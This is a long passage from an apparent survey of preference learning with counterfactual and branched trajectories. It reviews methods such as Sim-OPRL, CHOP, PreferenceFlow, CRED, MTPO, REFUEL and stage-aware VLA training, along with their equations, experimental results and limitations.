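One remedy is to choose alternatives that are likely to differ. Wilson and colleagues keep a set of policies that fit the answers so far and look for a start state from which two of them behave differently. If no pair's expected difference exceeds a threshold after a certain number of tries, they use the most different pair they found. They argue that people find similar runs hard to judge and make more mistakes on them. But two routes can look very different and have the same return.

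Lee and colleagues used hints for a similar reason. An agent that had just done something unsafe would probably do it again if the program only prompted it to try again. Even with a hint, the agent repeated the same action in 67 of 743 candidate pairs, and the filters removed those 67. A hint makes the alternative more informative but less typical of the agent, which might never have tried the safe action without help. The short imitation stage before DPO was meant to make such actions more likely without the hint.

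## How are counterfactual trajectories obtained when the world cannot be reset?

A language model's state is the text so far, so a program can restore an earlier state exactly by copying the text up to any token, then sample a different continuation. But if the model has acted on something outside the text, such as by booking a flight, copying the text doesn't undo that action.

Simulators usually allow the same thing if the program can save and reload their full state. *AVERT-VLN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this to make 20,000 runs in which a simulated robot loses its way while following written directions through a building. The program restores an earlier point in a run and either sends the robot towards the wrong room or object or makes it keep searching although its target is in view. The simulator then plays out what happens next. Before each run, the program checks that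 the simulator is back in the earlier state and that the robot can see and reach the new target. The runs are used to train a second network to notice when a robot is lost.

A robot that has just spilled water in a real corridor cannot be returned to the exact state it was in before the spill. A person can refill the cup and carry the robot back to the point where it could have acted differently, but the floor is now wet, the battery is lower and the people who were walking past have gone. Researchers have looked for other ways to get a second attempt from the same state, because it would remove the differences between start states that make labels noisy.

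### Running the alternative in a learned model

One way is to learn a simulator from recordings. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, had settings such as intensive care in mind, where trying out treatments on patients is unsafe but clinicians can say which of two courses of treatment went better. Their method, Sim-OPRL, starts from trajectories that an unknown policy produced:

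1. It fits a model of the transitions to the recordings and keeps track of all the other models that fit nearly as well.
2. It simulates trajectories in the fitted model and asks an expert to compare two of them. It chooses questions that narrow down which policy could be the best one, instead of trying to learn the reward everywhere.
3. It fits a reward function to the answers so far, again keeping track of the alternatives that fit nearly as well, and returns to step 2 until it has used up its questions.
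4. It picks the policy with the highest estimated return after subtracting penalties for uncertainty about the rewards and the transitions.

In OPRL, an earlier method, the expert compares pairs of trajectories taken directly from the recordings. At Section 4's two junctions, labels on the recorded routes could never show which turns earned reward. Comparing the two missing routes would show this, and a model learned from the recordings can simulate them if a turn leads to the same place whatever the robot did before. Pace and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for simulated trajectories than for recorded ones, and Sim-OPRL also performed better than OPRL in their experiments.

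The labels can't correct the model, however. For OPRL, which also trains its policy in a learned model, the bound on how far the policy falls short of the best one is, leaving out constants and logarithms,

$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\;\lesssim\;\underbrace{\frac{H R_{\max} C_T}{\sqrt{N_o}}}_{\text{transitions}}+\underbrace{\frac{\kappa\, C_R}{\sqrt{N_p}}}_{\text{rewards}}.$$

Here $N_o$ is the number of recorded transitions, $N_p$ the number of comparisons, $H$ the number of steps and $R_{\max}$ the highest possible return. The two $C$ terms measure how poorly the recordings cover the best policy, and $\kappa$ grows as the preference probabilities flatten out. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the second term and leaves the first unchanged.

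### How a wrong model produces a false preference

Bhamidipaty and colleagues, whose method asks people which predictions look realistic, illustrate the danger with two simulated runs that have the same start and goal. One goes around a wall and takes seven steps. The other takes three because the learned model lets it pass through the wall. If each step subtracts 1 point, a labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model and judges the runs by task performance prefers the run through the wall 98% of the time.

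The labeller correctly judges the two runs, since arriving in three steps is better than arriving in seven. The preference becomes false when training credits walking into the wall, which happens immediately if a method trains the policy directly on the pair. A reward model that scores only arrival and elapsed time may learn something true from the same label, but a policy trained inside the faulty simulator will still head for the wall.

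Pace and colleagues limit the damage through pessimism. The penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$u_T(s,a)=R_{\max}\max_{T_1,T_2\in\mathcal T}\big\|T_1(\cdot\mid s,a)-T_2(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1,$$

where $\mathcal T$ is the set of transition models that fit the recordings nearly as well as the best one. Suppose one of these models stops the robot at the wall and another lets it through. Their predictions don't overlap, so the distance between them is 2 and the penalty is twice the highest return any trajectory can earn. No policy that walks into the wall will then look attractive.

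If every model in the set predicts that the robot gets through, the penalty is zero. The theory excludes this case by assuming that the true transitions are among the candidates, but this assumption may not hold for a neural network trained on recordings without collisions. Pessimism also penalises good actions that are missing from the recordings. It affects which policy the program chooses, but does not correct a label that an expert has already given.

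Bhamidipaty and colleagues instead repair the learned dynamics model. They ask which of two runs is more physically realistic and use the Bradley-Terry formula with a different score, the log-probability that the dynamics model gives to the whole run. Training on the answers makes the model less likely to predict passing through walls. The same two clips can therefore be used to train either a reward model or a dynamics model, depending on whether the question is about the task or about physical realism.

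Small errors matter too, because each simulated step starts from the result of the previous one. If every prediction is off by 1 cm and the model enlarges existing errors by 20% per step, the simulated robot can be 26 cm out of place after ten steps, compared with 10 cm if the model doesn't enlarge errors. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound on the loss in return when both the transitions and the rewards come from learned models. The bound is tighter when small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. The paper also shows that random reward errors that average to zero don't bias the policy's updates, and that running more simulated trajectories reduces the extra noise. More trajectories don't correct an error that is present in every run, such as a wall missing from the model, and instead reinforce the policy's mistake.

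### Paths drawn on a recorded scene

The labeller can also imagine how each alternative would turn out. In *CHOP*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026) draw alternative paths on an image from a robot's camera and ask people which one the robot should take. The images come from SCAND, a dataset recorded while people steered robots through public spaces by remote control.

Each scene has four candidate paths. One is the path the robot took, and two are copies of it rotated left and right by random angles. For the fourth, an annotator says whether the robot should have kept further to one side, and the program draws a longer or shorter path on that side. Four candidates make six pairs, so 187,920 scenes gave about 1.13 million comparisons. Two of the eight annotators judged each scene, and they agreed 79.3% of the time.

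Two methods train the robot's policy using the labels. The simpler one, CHOP-SFT, finds the path that won the most comparisons in each scene and trains the policy to imitate it. CHOP-RFT fits a reward model that scores a path given an image, then adjusts the policy so that its paths score higher, with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained policy's path. On test scenes, the reward model ranked 83% of pairs the same way people did.

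CHOP-SFT and CHOP-RFT were each tested on three pretrained navigation policies and compared with the same policies trained to imitate the recorded paths. On recorded test scenes, the number of planned paths that passed within a robot's width of an obstacle fell by an average of 49.7% with CHOP-SFT and 53.1% with CHOP-RFT. On a four-legged robot in three crowded indoor scenes, the policies trained on recorded paths reached the goal in 9 of 45 runs, compared with 22 for CHOP-SFT and 25 for CHOP-RFT.

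These results are good evidence that the labels help, but a lead of three runs doesn't show that the reward model is better than imitation. The benefits were also uneven. After CHOP-SFT, one of the policies, ViNT, collided or needed a person to step in more often in two of the three scenes. The average rose from 1.0 to 1.8 per run in one scene and from 0.8 to 1.2 in the other.

None of the alternatives in CHOP shows what would have happened, so the annotator has to look at a line on an image and imagine where the pedestrians will go. In Section 2's shortcut example, labels on single runs favoured the risky route because most of the runs went well. Someone who compares two drawn routes isn't shown a lucky run and can weigh the risk directly, although they may misjudge it.

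The set of candidates is a more serious limitation. If the robot should have stopped and waited, no rotated copy of its path will include that behavior. Pairs that annotators mark "both bad" are removed, so the scenes in which the robot most needs a different behavior may contribute the fewest labels.

### When a person takes over

A person who grabs the controls shows what they think the robot should do and implies that it is better than what the robot was about to do. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, turn each such correction into several preferences. (They shorten the name to PPL, but their method has nothing to do with the policy-labelled PPL in Section 5.)

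In their driving task, the policy proposes an action $a_n$, and a predictor works out where the car would go if it repeated that one action for ten steps, or one second. The predicted path appears on the driver's screen. If it leads to a crash, the driver takes over with an action $a_h$. The program then records that $a_h$ is better than $a_n$ in the current state and in each of the next $L$ predicted states. With $L$ equal to 4, every moment of human driving gives five preference pairs. The loss for these pairs is

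$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(a_h\mid\tilde s)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(a_n\mid\tilde s)\big),$$

where $\tilde s$ is the current or predicted state. A second loss trains the policy to imitate the driver in the states where they really drove.

The world does not need to be reset, because counterfactual states can be predicted. A driver who intervenes early keeps the car out of danger, but the data contain no dangerous states for the policy to learn from. Predicted states fill this gap. They can come from a simulator or from a simple formula for how a vehicle moves, with all other traffic assumed to stand still.

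After 10,000 steps of training with human drivers, about 12 minutes, the policy completed 76% of its test drives and had needed 2,900 steps of human control. The best competing method completed 46% and needed 4,900. Cai and colleagues also tested changes to parts of their method, with a trained network in place of the human driver. The table shows the results.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
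| Full method | 81% |
| Simple vehicle formula as the predictor | 78% |
| Imitation in real states, no preference pairs | 42% |
| Preference pairs, no imitation in real states | 4% |
| Imitation in predicted states, rejected actions discarded | 36% |
| Random action in place of the expert's in each pair | 45% |
| Random action in place of the policy's in each pair | 38% |

Imitating the expert's action in the predicted states worked no better than imitating it only in the real ones, but training on preference pairs, which contain the same actions in the same states, almost doubled the success rate. A likely reason is that the driver's steering angle, though slightly wrong three tenths of a second later, is still better than the policy's, which is all a preference requires. The choice of loss also mattered. DPO reached 80%, with the help of a reference policy trained on 10,000 expert steps,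 while two other preference losses reached only 35% and 32%.

The method's weakness is that nobody has judged the predicted states. Suppose the car is drifting towards a parked van on its right and the driver steers left. Steering left would still be correct two tenths of a second later. A second later, the car would already have hit the van or passed it, and the driver might want to brake or straighten up. With a horizon of ten steps, the program would still record a preference for steering left in that predicted state.

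Cai and colleagues express the trade-off in a bound on how much worse the policy is than the human:

$$J(\pi_h)-J(\pi_n)=O\big(\sqrt{\epsilon+\delta_{\mathrm{pref}}}+\delta_{\mathrm{dist}}\big).$$

The term $\epsilon$ is the error left over from training. Looking further ahead reduces $\delta_{\mathrm{dist}}$, the mismatch between the states in the data and the states the policy visits, but increases $\delta_{\mathrm{pref}}$, the error in the labels. In the driving task, performance improved as $L$ rose from 2 to 4, a horizon of only 0.4 seconds, and got worse with longer horizons. All the experiments were in simulation, and the method assumes the person always knows the right correction.

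### Asking the policy what it would have done

*PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also learns from interventions but uses only states that really occurred. Its robot arm plugs in connectors such as USB and Ethernet cables. When a person takes over, the program divides their actions into overlapping ten-step chunks, each a third of a second long. For each chunk, it samples what the robot's policy would have done from the same starting state, and labels the human's chunk as preferred to the policy's. The robot never carries out the rejected chunk, so the program doesn't need to restore the scene.

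A preference model learns to score chunks from these pairs, while the policy stays frozen. The policy generates movements by gradually turning random noise into motor commands, and at each stage the program nudges the commands toward a higher score. With 50 intervention episodes per task, the success rate over four tasks rose from 69% to 90.5%, each measured over 200 attempts. Training the policy to imitate the same interventions gave 84.5%. When the researchers randomly reversed labels, success fell to 63.5%, below the unaided policy's 69%.

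The two chunks start in the same state, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the person watches the connector and adjusts throughout, while the policy has to commit to all ten steps from a single observation. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes comparisons of longer chunks less reliable.

Every preferred chunk also comes from a human and every rejected one from the robot, so a network could fit the labels perfectly by learning to recognise how people move a joystick. Success fell to 77% when the network scored all ten steps together instead of separately, and the researchers suspect that this shortcut was the reason. The test with reversed labels can't rule the shortcut out, because randomising the labels also makes human style useless as a clue. It is more reassuring that success rose to 92% when the program sampled five chunks from the frozen policy and executed the one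 with the highest score. All five came from the robot, so the score must have captured something that distinguishes its better movements from its worse ones.

### Trajectories built for a purpose

The alternatives so far start from something a robot did. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead constructs trajectories to find out what a person wants, an idea developed in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025). "Counterfactual" here refers to a hypothetical reward rather than a different action from a branch state.

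CRED assumes that a trajectory's reward is a weighted sum $w^\top\Phi(\xi)$ of known features, such as the distance travelled on grass, and keeps a probability distribution over the weights $w$. To create a question, it draws a varied set of possible weights and works out the best trajectory for each one. It then chooses the pair whose answer should reduce its uncertainty the most:

$$\max_{\xi_A,\xi_B}\;H(w)-\mathbb E_I\big[H(w\mid I)\big],$$

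where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $I$ is the person's answer.

Suppose a delivery robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that the customer minds it crossing the lawn and that the customer doesn't. If each hypothesis scores its own best route 2 points above the other's, one answer about which route the customer prefers gives 0.47 of a possible 1 bit of information, and three identical answers make one hypothesis 99.75% likely. If the lawn isn't on the way, both hypotheses lead to the same route and the answer gives no information. CRED therefore also searches for imaginary surroundings in which the hypotheses disagree, for example by turning a paved street into grass.

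In three simulated domains, with ten simulated users in each, the rewards learned with CRED had correlations of 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906 with the true rewards. In a study with 25 people who answered six questions per task, the median correlations were 0.97 for carrying a cup over a cluttered table and 0.78 for choosing a delivery route. The strongest competitor reached 0.75 and 0.57, but the difference on the table task wasn't statistically significant. Participants were told what to prefer, such as not moving the cup over electronics, so the study tested how well CRED recovers a known preference.

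CRED's main weakness is that people can reveal preferences only about features the designer has listed. If a customer objects to noise and noise isn't a feature, no question will reveal the objection. CRED also needs a simulator or planner that can find the best trajectory for any weights in any environment, and Tung and colleagues list the amount of computation this takes as a limitation.

*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) edits existing trajectories to help with credit assignment. Language and vision models replace the human labeller. When they clearly prefer one of two robot trajectories, GPT-4o picks a step in it that seems responsible and spoils it, for instance by closing the gripper slightly late. It may also smooth the two or three steps on either side, but it leaves the rest unchanged. The program discards large edits and keeps the others only if the language model judges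 the edited trajectory worse than the original.

The reward model trains on the resulting pair with an extra loss,

$$\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{edited}}\log\big(1+e^{\,r(s_t^{\mathrm{cf}})-r(s_t)}\big)+\sum_{t\,\notin\,\text{edited}}\big(r(s_t)-r(s_t^{\mathrm{cf}})\big)^2,$$

where $s_t^{\mathrm{cf}}$ is the state in the edited version. The first part is the Bradley-Terry loss for single steps, so the blame goes to the edited step instead of being spread over the whole clip. The second part keeps the other rewards the same. For untouched steps it is zero anyway, because the states are identical.

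PRIMT outperformed the other methods that use AI labels on eight simulated tasks. On two of them, it also beat the standard method trained with labels from the true reward. In tests on two tasks, removing either the edited trajectories or the extra loss clearly reduced final performance.

The edited trajectory may, however, be physically impossible. If the edit makes the gripper close too late to catch a cube, the cube would stay on the table, but the rest of the record still shows the robot lifting it. The edit therefore contains what the language model labels a mistake, but not its consequences. Because the same model writes the edit and checks that it is worse than the original, an error in how the model interprets the task can pass both steps.

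### Which alternatives come from the policy in training?

Only some of these alternatives are things the robot itself would do.

| Method | What the labels compare | From the policy in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Sim-OPRL | Simulated runs of policies that might be optimal | Not necessarily |
| CHOP | A recorded path and altered copies | No |
| Predictive Preference Learning | A human action and the policy's action | The rejected action is |
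| PreferenceFlow | A human chunk and the policy's chunk | The rejected chunk comes from the frozen policy being guided |
| CRED | The best trajectories for hypothetical rewards | No |
| PRIMT | A trajectory and an edited copy | The original usually is; the edit isn't |

Sim-OPRL and CRED can produce policy-sampled trajectories in the sense of Section 6, because a stated policy chooses the actions. But that policy reflects a hypothesis about what the person wants, and it may behave quite differently from the policy the robot runs.

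This does little harm when the purpose is to learn a reward that scores outcomes. The policy's own behaviour can even be a poor source of questions. Tung and colleagues compared CRED with a policy that was trained on the current best guess of the reward and took a random action a quarter of the time. The rewards learned from that policy's trajectories levelled off at about 60% accuracy. If the current guess penalises grass, the robot rarely crosses any, so people seldom get a chance to say that they don't mind.

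For correcting a policy, by contrast, the policy's own sample is useful because it shows which behavior to suppress. A label against an action the policy would never take changes little, which fits the result that replacing the policy's action with a random one cut the success rate from 81% to 38%.

A preferred alternative from another source also doesn't show whether the robot can carry it out. Testing this would require continuing the current policy from both branches, as in Section 6, and none of the six methods does this on a real robot. In CHOP, an annotator may choose a narrow gap between two pedestrians because the drawn line passes through the middle, but a robot that learns from this choice may drift off the line and hit one of them. This may be one reason ViNT collided more often in two scenes after learning to imitate the preferred paths, although with five runs per scene the increase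 could also be due to chance.

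## Which kind of preference suits pretrained agents that act over many steps?

Unlike the real robots in Section 7, a chatbot can return to an earlier moment, try something else and let its current policy finish both attempts. But a conversation is still a sequential problem, in which the state is the transcript so far, the action is a whole reply, and the transition is whatever the user writes next. For an agent that uses tools, the transition comes from a website or a booking system instead of a user. Such transitions can involve chance (Section 2).

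Suppose two conversations start with the same request for help booking a train. In one, the assistant asks for the date. In the other, it lists every departure that week. By the third turn, the first user has given a date and the second is complaining. The assistant's third replies answer different messages, so comparing them has the same problem as comparing a clip of an upright robot with a clip of a fallen one. To keep a shared start, either labellers can compare whole conversations from the first message, or a program can generate two continuations of the same transcript.

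### Comparing finished conversations

Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, compare whole conversations. They argue that a labeller often can't judge a reply without seeing where it leads. For example, a car dealer who asks for a very high price may be losing the sale or opening a negotiation.

Their main algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), looks for a Nash equilibrium, meaning a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy. It doesn't use a reward model, so it allows for preferences that no reward can express. For example, if people prefer lectures to quizzes, quizzes to discussions and discussions to lectures, no set of three scores fits their choices, but a teacher who mixes the three can still win at least half the comparisons against any other teacher.

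To give credit to single turns, MTPO defines the value of a reply $a_h$ at turn $h$ as

$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(s_h,a_h)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[P(s_{H+1}\succ\pi')-\alpha\sum_{h'=h}^{H}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)[s_{h'}]\;\Big|\;s_h,a_h\Big],$$

where $s_{H+1}$ is the finished conversation, $\pi'$ is the rival policy and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for leaving the reference policy. The rival starts from the first message, not from the current turn. If a teacher has already bored the student, every reply may lead to a conversation that usually loses, but a reply that wins 20% of the time is still better than one that wins 10%. During training, the rival is the current policy itself. The program generates two conversations from each prompt, and a preference model estimates the probability that one is better.

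Lang and colleagues tested this by having one language model teach a topic to another, which played a student with a favourite way of learning. Gemini Ultra, a Google model, supplied the preference labels and judged the results instead of people. With 3-billion-parameter models, ordinary RLHF on whole conversations beat RLHF on single replies in 82% of comparisons, and the best version of MTPO beat whole-conversation RLHF in 86%. With 770-million-parameter models, the figures were 55% and 71%.

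One baseline from Lang and colleagues resembles the branching in Section 6. It continued two replies to the same transcript to the end of the conversation, then labeled the replies by which conversation turned out better. Whole-conversation RLHF still won 59% of its comparisons against RLHF trained on those labels, this time with a smaller model as the judge. Lang and colleagues suggest that the labels became biased as the policy changed, and that comparing replies to one transcript never compares different paths through a conversation. The first reason is a good one to keep generating new continuations during training. The second matters less if a fixed reward explains the preferences, because improving the reply to every transcript then improves the whole conversation.

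MTPO's objective also has a weakness when outcomes vary. In Section 2's shortcut example, the risky route won 58.5% of its comparisons with the safe one. Without the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, a policy trained with MTPO would therefore always take the shortcut, however bad a crash was.

### Two continuations of one conversation

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, go back to one transcript and continue it twice. Their method, REFUEL, works as follows:

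1. The current policy talks to a simulated user for up to five turns.
2. The program picks one of those turns at random and restores the transcript to the point just before the policy's reply. The policy writes another reply and continues to the same final turn.
3. A reward model scores both finished conversations.
4. The policy learns to match the difference between the two scores. Once it has trained on a large batch of such pairs, the loop starts again with the updated policy.

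If the shared transcript is $s$, the two replies are $y$ and $y'$, and the conversations score $r$ and $r'$, the loss is

$$\left(\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid s)}{\pi_t(y\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid s)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s)}\right]-(r-r')\right)^2,$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy that held the conversations and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. The normalising term cancels because both replies follow the same transcript, as in DPO, and there is no end term because both conversations are complete. That leaves chance, which the squared error handles. The best fit to a set of noisy numbers under squared error is their average, and the average of $r-r'$ is the difference between the two replies' $Q$ values.

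In the shortcut example, a run over the shortcut scores 1 point more than the safe route four times in five and 11 points less otherwise, an average difference of −1.4 points. With $\eta = 1$, one round of REFUEL would lower the robot's use of the shortcut from 50% to 19.8%, whereas DPO raised it to 58.5%. A second round would lower it to 5.7%, because REFUEL measures each change from the current policy instead of a fixed reference.

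REFUEL needs numerical scores to do this, so any mistakes in the reward model pass into the policy. Each transcript also supplies only one pair of continuations, so the averaging depends on the network treating similar conversations alike.

Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and used Llama-3.1-70B to simulate the user. The table compares four versions of the same regression method. Each figure is the percentage of conversations in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original, and the average covers all five turns.

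| Who wrote the earlier turns | Turn trained | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded dialogues | Last only | 60.0 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Recorded dialogues | Any | 58.3 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Current policy | Last only | 55.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Current policy (REFUEL) | Any | 55.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

The first row resembles a common way of applying a response-level method to dialogue, which treats everything before the last reply as a long prompt. This version gave the best opening replies of the four, but the worst fifth replies. A model trained this way learns to continue conversations that another model began, but in use it has to continue its own. Training on the model's own conversations and training on earlier turns each helped by about the same amount.

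The test used 500 conversations, so each figure for a single turn has a standard error of about 2 points. REFUEL's lead over the third row at turn 5 is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. REFUEL also beat the much larger Llama-3.1-70B at turns 4 and 5, though Llama did better on average.

A second experiment replaced the simulated user with questions fixed in advance. On reasoning dialogues, REFUEL won 79.6% of its comparisons with the original model, while the version that branched from recorded dialogues won 34.4%. Both methods used two continuations of a shared transcript. Sharing a transcript therefore isn't enough if the policy would rarely reach that transcript itself.

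### Whole runs, segments or single steps?

More recently, researchers have trained agents that search the web or operate software, where one attempt can involve dozens of actions. The simplest approach is to treat the whole attempt as one long response.

In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used preferences between whole attempts to train an agent that answers research questions by searching the web. They first trained the agent, Qwen3-8B, to imitate 33,000 successful runs. It then made several attempts at each question, and another language model scored them for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. They paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, which gave about 21,000 pairs for DPO after filtering.

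DPO improved the agent on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 percentage points. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, its score rose from 47.6% to 51.5%. Training needed no new web searches, whereas a trial of online reinforcement learning cost about $350 in search fees for 50 training steps. The gains are modest, but they show that whole-run pairs can help an agent that already works. The experiment didn't compare whole runs with shorter segments, so it doesn't establish that whole runs are the best unit.

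Choosing the best and worst attempts can also reward luck. Suppose Section 2's robot makes eight runs and takes the shortcut half the time. There is an 89% chance that at least two runs will take the shortcut and succeed, making the two best runs both shortcuts. Any pair that compares one of them with a safe run then teaches the robot to take the shortcut. A research agent faces the same risk if one search happens to return the right page and an equally sensible one does not.

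*Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* gives a reason to use preferences over units shorter than a whole run. Prior authorization is an insurer's advance approval of a medical procedure. In this study, Sharifullin, Gorshkov and Clay (2026) trained an agent to choose which passages of an insurer's rules to read and when to stop. Its training runs lasted 3 to 8 steps, but in the test it could take up to 20. They report that DPO on whole runs did not work for runs longer than those in training, although they give no score for it.

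They therefore paired each action in a higher-return run with the action at the same step of a lower-return run. The agent trained on these pairs made the right decision 92% of the time, after 10.6 steps on average. An agent that only imitated the training data was equally accurate but always used all 20 steps. A program with fixed rules determined which decisions were correct.

The DPO formula suggests one reason step pairs could help. Suppose the policy already favours the better run by 0.5 points at each of eight steps, with $\beta$ equal to 1. A whole-run pair adds these to a total of 4, so the gradient weight on each step falls to 0.018. With eight separate step pairs, the weight on each step is 0.38. But neither kind of pair contains a state from step 9 or later, so the agent still has to generalise to longer runs.

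These step pairs are matched by step number, not by state. By step 4, the agent may have read different passages in the two runs, in which case the start values from Section 2 don't cancel. Every action in the better run also counts as better, including reading a useless passage before finding the right one. Sharifullin and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail elsewhere. Their environment was deterministic, so the result doesn't show how well step pairs work when outcomes are random.

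Matching steps by number is harder when one run contains actions that the other leaves out. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization*, trained phone agents for users who favor either privacy or convenience. People carried out 151 tasks in both roles. A run for the privacy role might include extra steps, such as refusing a permission or logging out at the end, so the method fills the gaps in the shorter run with placeholders. It then gives more weight to steps that affect privacy and ignores positions where the preferred run has a placeholder. It scored 46.2 on following the user's privacy preference, compared with 31.9 for DPO. Ignoring those positions is a drawback when the user values convenience, because they contain the extra privacy steps in the rejected run that the agent should learn to skip.

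A segment can avoid these problems if it runs from a shared state to the end of the task, as REFUEL's continuations do. Such a segment has no start or end term, and its label covers only what happened after the choice. A three-turn extract from the middle of a conversation has neither advantage.

### More than one good way to continue

The pairs so far have a winner and a loser, but an agent can often complete a task in several ways. An agent looking for a laptop charger could search by brand or filter by price. DPO on successful and failed runs doesn't specify how to divide probability between these two approaches, so the agent may settle on one. If it settles on searching by brand, it has no alternative when the brand page stops working.

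*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build training data for pretrained agents that act over many steps. A program restores a state from partway through a successful run. A large expert model then suggests other actions and continues each one to the end, where the environment checks whether the task succeeded. Each restored state then has several branches, labelled as successes or failures.

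Pairs of a successful and a failed branch use the ordinary DPO loss. For two successful branches, the target is a ratio of their probabilities instead of a winner. If the reference policy gives one successful branch four times the probability of another, the default setting takes the square root of that ratio, so the target is two to one, which keeps the first branch more likely without eliminating the second.

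Ko and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Replacing pairs from separate runs with pairs that branch from the same restored state raised DPO's success rate by 8 and 16 percentage points on two grid-based games. This fits *SafeBranch*'s finding that same-state pairs worked better than separate runs, but where the comparisons fell in the run may explain part of the gain. With separate runs, 79.3% of the comparisons fell in the first fifth of the run. With restored states, 56.4% fell in the second half, so the agent also learned about later decisions.

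The success labels also depend on which model continues the task. A branch counts as successful if the expert, which has 122 billion parameters, can finish the task from there. As with the robot that could carry one cup or two, the smaller model may learn to choose a route that it can't complete.

### Robots that start from vision-language models

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) adapts a network pretrained on images and text to control a robot. It takes camera images and an instruction as input and outputs motor commands. Like a chatbot, it can already do something useful before preference training begins, so it can serve as its own reference policy. This makes methods for language models easier to apply, but the robot's actions can still have unexpected results.

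Trajectory-wise preference optimization (TPO) applies DPO to whole robot runs. Xu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *STARE-VLA*, write the score of a run of $T$ steps as

$$q(\tau)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

and put the difference between a successful and a failed run into the usual loss. The labels come from success checks. Dividing by $T$ stops long runs from dominating, but it breaks part of the derivation behind DPO, in which the start value cancels only if the log ratios are added up. If the start is worth 10 points and the runs last 10 and 20 steps, dividing by length leaves 1 point in one score and half a point in the other.

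Xu and colleagues are more concerned about how TPO assigns credit. If a robot picks up a cup correctly, carries it to a plate and lets go too early, TPO makes every action in the run less likely, including the good grasp. Their alternative divides each run into stages, which for this task are reaching, grasping, transporting and placing. Fixed rules detect when each stage ends. For example, grasping ends when the robot has lifted the object above a small height.

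The stage-aware version compares two attempts at the same stage only if the robot completed the previous stage. It also subtracts a penalty from each score, such as the average distance between the gripper and the cup while the robot is reaching. The penalty for a recorded stage is fixed, so it changes how strongly a pair affects the policy but not which actions in the stage get the credit.

Comparing stages makes the starting states more alike but not identical, since one robot may reach the cup from above and another from the side. The state in which a stage ends also still matters, because a robot that holds the cup by its rim has completed the grasp but is more likely to drop it on the way. The full training pipeline, which also included imitation and online reinforcement learning, reached success rates of 98.0% and 96.4% on two sets of simulated tasks. These figures therefore don't show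 how much the stage comparisons contributed.

Another approach compares a group of runs instead of a pair. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO-VLA*, build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from language-model training. The policy makes several attempts from the same initial observation and instruction. Each attempt gets a reward $r^i$ from a success check, its return or both, and its advantage is

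$$A_i=\frac{r^i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

If three attempts succeed with a reward of 1 and one fails with a reward of 0, GRPO gives each success an advantage of +0.58 and the failure an advantage of −1.73. This comparison requires the robot to return to the start of a task between attempts, but not to the middle of one. However, GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, so a good grasp is penalized if a bad release later makes the attempt fail.

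Guo and colleagues give extra weight to actions that seem to decide the outcome. They look for sudden changes in a robot's motor commands during successful attempts, since these often occur when the robot switches between stages of a task, such as from approaching an object to grasping it. They then estimate how much the expected reward would fall if the action were slightly different. Estimating this counterfactual by trial requires returning to the point where the robot took the action or replaying the run. The search multiplies each change in the commands by the attempt's outcome. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, every action in a failed attempt scores zero, so the search can't identify the mistake that caused the failure.

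### When the robot already succeeds but the user wants something else

Success checks can't show that someone would like the robot to move faster or lift a cup higher over an obstacle. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, designed their method for such wishes. The robot makes a batch of attempts, and the user picks the ones they like best. One branch of the policy learns from those attempts, and another learns from all successful attempts so far. The program combines the two to favour behaviour that is more common among the preferred attempts:

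$$p_w(\tau)\propto p(\tau)\left(\frac{p^+(\tau)}{p(\tau)}\right)^{w}.$$

Here $p$ describes the robot's general behaviour, $p^+$ the preferred attempts, and $w$ the strength of the guidance. If high lifts make up 10% of all attempts and 20% of the preferred ones, setting $w$ to 1 gives 20% high lifts, and setting it to 3 gives 56%. The new policy then produces another batch of attempts, which may include lifts higher than any in the first. People could not have rewarded these lifts in a single round of labelling, because they had not seen them yet.

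On a real robot arm, three rounds of 50 attempts each raised the maximum height of a cube from 10.7 cm to 19.8 cm. In other tests, the robot nearly halved the time it took and threw the cube 4.5 times as far. It still completed the task in more than 90% of attempts in most rounds. In simulation, however, stronger guidance lowered the success rate by 20–30%. Picking the fastest attempts shows that the user likes speed, but not how many dropped cubes they would accept to get it. Someone using the method would need to track task success separately and stop when it falls too far.

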